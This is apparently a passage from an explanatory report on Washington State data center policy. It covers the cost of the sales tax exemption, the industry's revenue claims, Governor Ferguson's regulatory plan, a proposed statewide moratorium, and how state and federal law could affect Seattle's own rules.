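Local taxes can't explain the whole difference. The state sales tax is 6.5%, and local sales taxes add roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. If the $200 million includes both, the state's share would still be roughly $124–153 million, well above the $75–85 million a year expected from the two repeals. The state may let existing data centers keep some exemptions, or it may expect companies to buy less equipment than in 2025.

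### The industry's case on tax revenue

Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, urged Ferguson to veto the April repeal. He argued that data centers had generated $1.8 billion in Washington state and local taxes in 2023, and that weaker incentives would put this revenue at risk.

The $1.8 billion is about 33 times the property tax that Grant County's ten largest taxpayers, seven of them data centers, paid in 2025. The larger figure probably includes taxes paid by suppliers and workers as well as by data centers. It also covers the whole industry, and the state would lose only the part that depended on the tax break.

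The exemption's cost to the state depends on how many data centers would have come without it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a new data center and its servers. Exempting all of that from the state sales tax would save the company $65 million. At 0.89%, the average rate those Grant County taxpayers paid, the data center would owe about $8.9 million in property tax in its first year. If the company would have built in Washington anyway, the state gave up $65 million for nothing. If the exemption persuaded it to come, the state lost no sales tax, and the added property tax went mostly to local governments.

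If property tax stayed constant, it would total $89 million over ten years. The exemption would then pay for itself only if it attracted about 42% of the data centers that used it:

65 ÷ (65 + 89) = 42%

Servers lose value quickly, which would raise that share, but the state can now collect sales tax on replacement servers, which would lower it. The state would still bear most of the cost, while Quincy and other host communities would receive much of the benefit.

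The industry's argument about competition is stronger. Robinson reported that 38 to 40 states offer tax breaks to data centers, so Washington would be unusual if it ended its last one. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition warned that this could make it harder for the state to attract projects that employ "tens of thousands of skilled trades people". But developers now care as much about available power as about cost, so taxes should matter less than they did in 2010.

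### Ferguson's plan

Ferguson announced the plan on 30 November at a Seattle event organized by environmental groups, with Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt. It has five main parts besides the tax change:

- Developers would have to pay for the power they use without raising other customers' bills.
- Data centers would have to meet strict water standards.
- They would have to contribute to the state's clean energy goals.
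- Operators would have to disclose their water and energy use.
- State and local agencies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

Doglio and Hunt have not finished the legislation. *Washington state sets its sights on data centers* (Santos, 2026) reports that Doglio told Axios it would go further than House Bill 2515, especially on reporting and transparency. The details will matter most for electricity. For example, a bill pending in New Jersey would make data centers above 100 MW pay at least 85% of their service costs for ten years. A rule like that would not have covered any average-sized Seattle proposal, and it would have left other customers to pay up to 15% of the service costs of the data centers it did cover.

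The plan has a better chance than the 2026 bill. Ferguson personally backs it, and told Santos that operators were already joining the negotiations. Voters across the country had also just supported limits on data centers. But the companies that fought House Bill 2515 can lobby again, and the tax change also has opponents. Senator Drew MacEwen, a Republican, said the state could find $25 million in many other ways "without shutting down another industry in this state".

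### The proposed three-year moratorium

*More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026) reported that more than 100 organizations want a complete pause on data center development in Washington. According to Sundberg, the pause would last three years and cover all new data center construction. The organizations' coalition called Ferguson's proposals "long overdue" but said they fell far short of its demands. Lauren Redfield, who had campaigned for Seattle's moratorium, argued that residents needed time for "real consideration of the myriad costs to communities".

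Some groups support both approaches. Front and Centered helped sponsor the event where Ferguson announced his plan, but also wants a moratorium alongside stronger rules.

A statewide pause would prevent developers from moving a project from Seattle to Tukwila or Quincy. It would also be much broader than Seattle's, because it would cover new colocation sites well below 20 MVA, some of which might serve hospitals and emergency call centers. The pause would last three years, longer than the 32-month building pause the US Supreme Court considered in *Tahoe-Sierra*, so landowners would have a somewhat stronger basis for a lawsuit.

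Quincy, which relies on data centers for much of its budget, could ask for an exemption from a statewide ban, as Jay did in Maine. Legislators could still allow data centers in places that want them, as New York partly did by leaving local permits alone, but each exemption would give developers a place to build.

### What a state law would change in Seattle

Washington's constitution lets cities make their own regulations as long as these don't conflict with state law. Seattle can usually adopt stricter rules if the legislature sets minimum standards, but it can't if the legislature sets a single standard for the whole state.

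| Subject | Seattle's own work | Likely effect of Ferguson's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | City Light's rates and queue, in force | Little change in Seattle, but similar protection for other utilities' customers |
| Water | City study, apparently late | A minimum standard the city could build on |
| Disclosure | Part of the benefits framework, due in February | Could make much of the city's version redundant |
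| Nondisclosure agreements | Not in the work plan | City Light could no longer sign them for data centers |
| Location | Zoning proposal, due in January | None announced, so the choice stays with the city |

The electricity rule would help Seattle mainly by giving developers less financial reason to build elsewhere. If every utility in the state had to charge data centers the full cost of serving them, a developer couldn't avoid that cost by moving to a suburb outside City Light's territory. Prices could still differ, because some utilities have cheaper power.

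Ferguson's announced priorities don't include limits on local zoning or moratoriums. Legislators could add such limits during negotiations, perhaps because companies would accept stricter state rules in return for uniform ones. Legislators could also exempt data centers from the state law on emergency moratoriums, which could prevent Seattle from renewing its pause.

Seattle will probably still have to act by June 2027, even if the state adopts everything Ferguson wants. Washington laws normally take effect 90 days after the session ends, which would be in late July 2027, about six weeks after the moratorium is due to lapse. Unless legislators declare an emergency to make the law take effect sooner, Seattle will need its own zoning rules or a renewal to cover the gap.

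### Could the federal government limit local pauses?

Congress could forbid local data center moratoriums, because valid federal laws override state and city ones. It is unclear whether any current federal measure would do so. In August, Foley & Lardner said states and cities were acting without a federal framework for the industry's growth.

A president generally can't cancel a city's zoning law by executive order unless Congress has granted that power. The federal government has other options, such as offering its own land for data centers, where city zoning generally doesn't apply. It already subsidizes data centers through a 2025 tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying servers and other equipment in the first year. Washington State's repeal wouldn't affect that deduction.

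The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, would stop new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that few expected it to advance. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

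Critics say broad moratoriums would help China compete in AI. This objection is much stronger against a national pause than against Seattle's, because a developer turned away from SoDo can still build elsewhere in the United States. Because developers can easily move projects, a city's ban is less effective but also less harmful to the country.

Seattle might keep considerable control over large data centers even if a federal law banned moratoriums. Federal law mostly leaves retail electricity rates to states and local utilities, so City Light could probably keep charging these centers more and making them wait for power.
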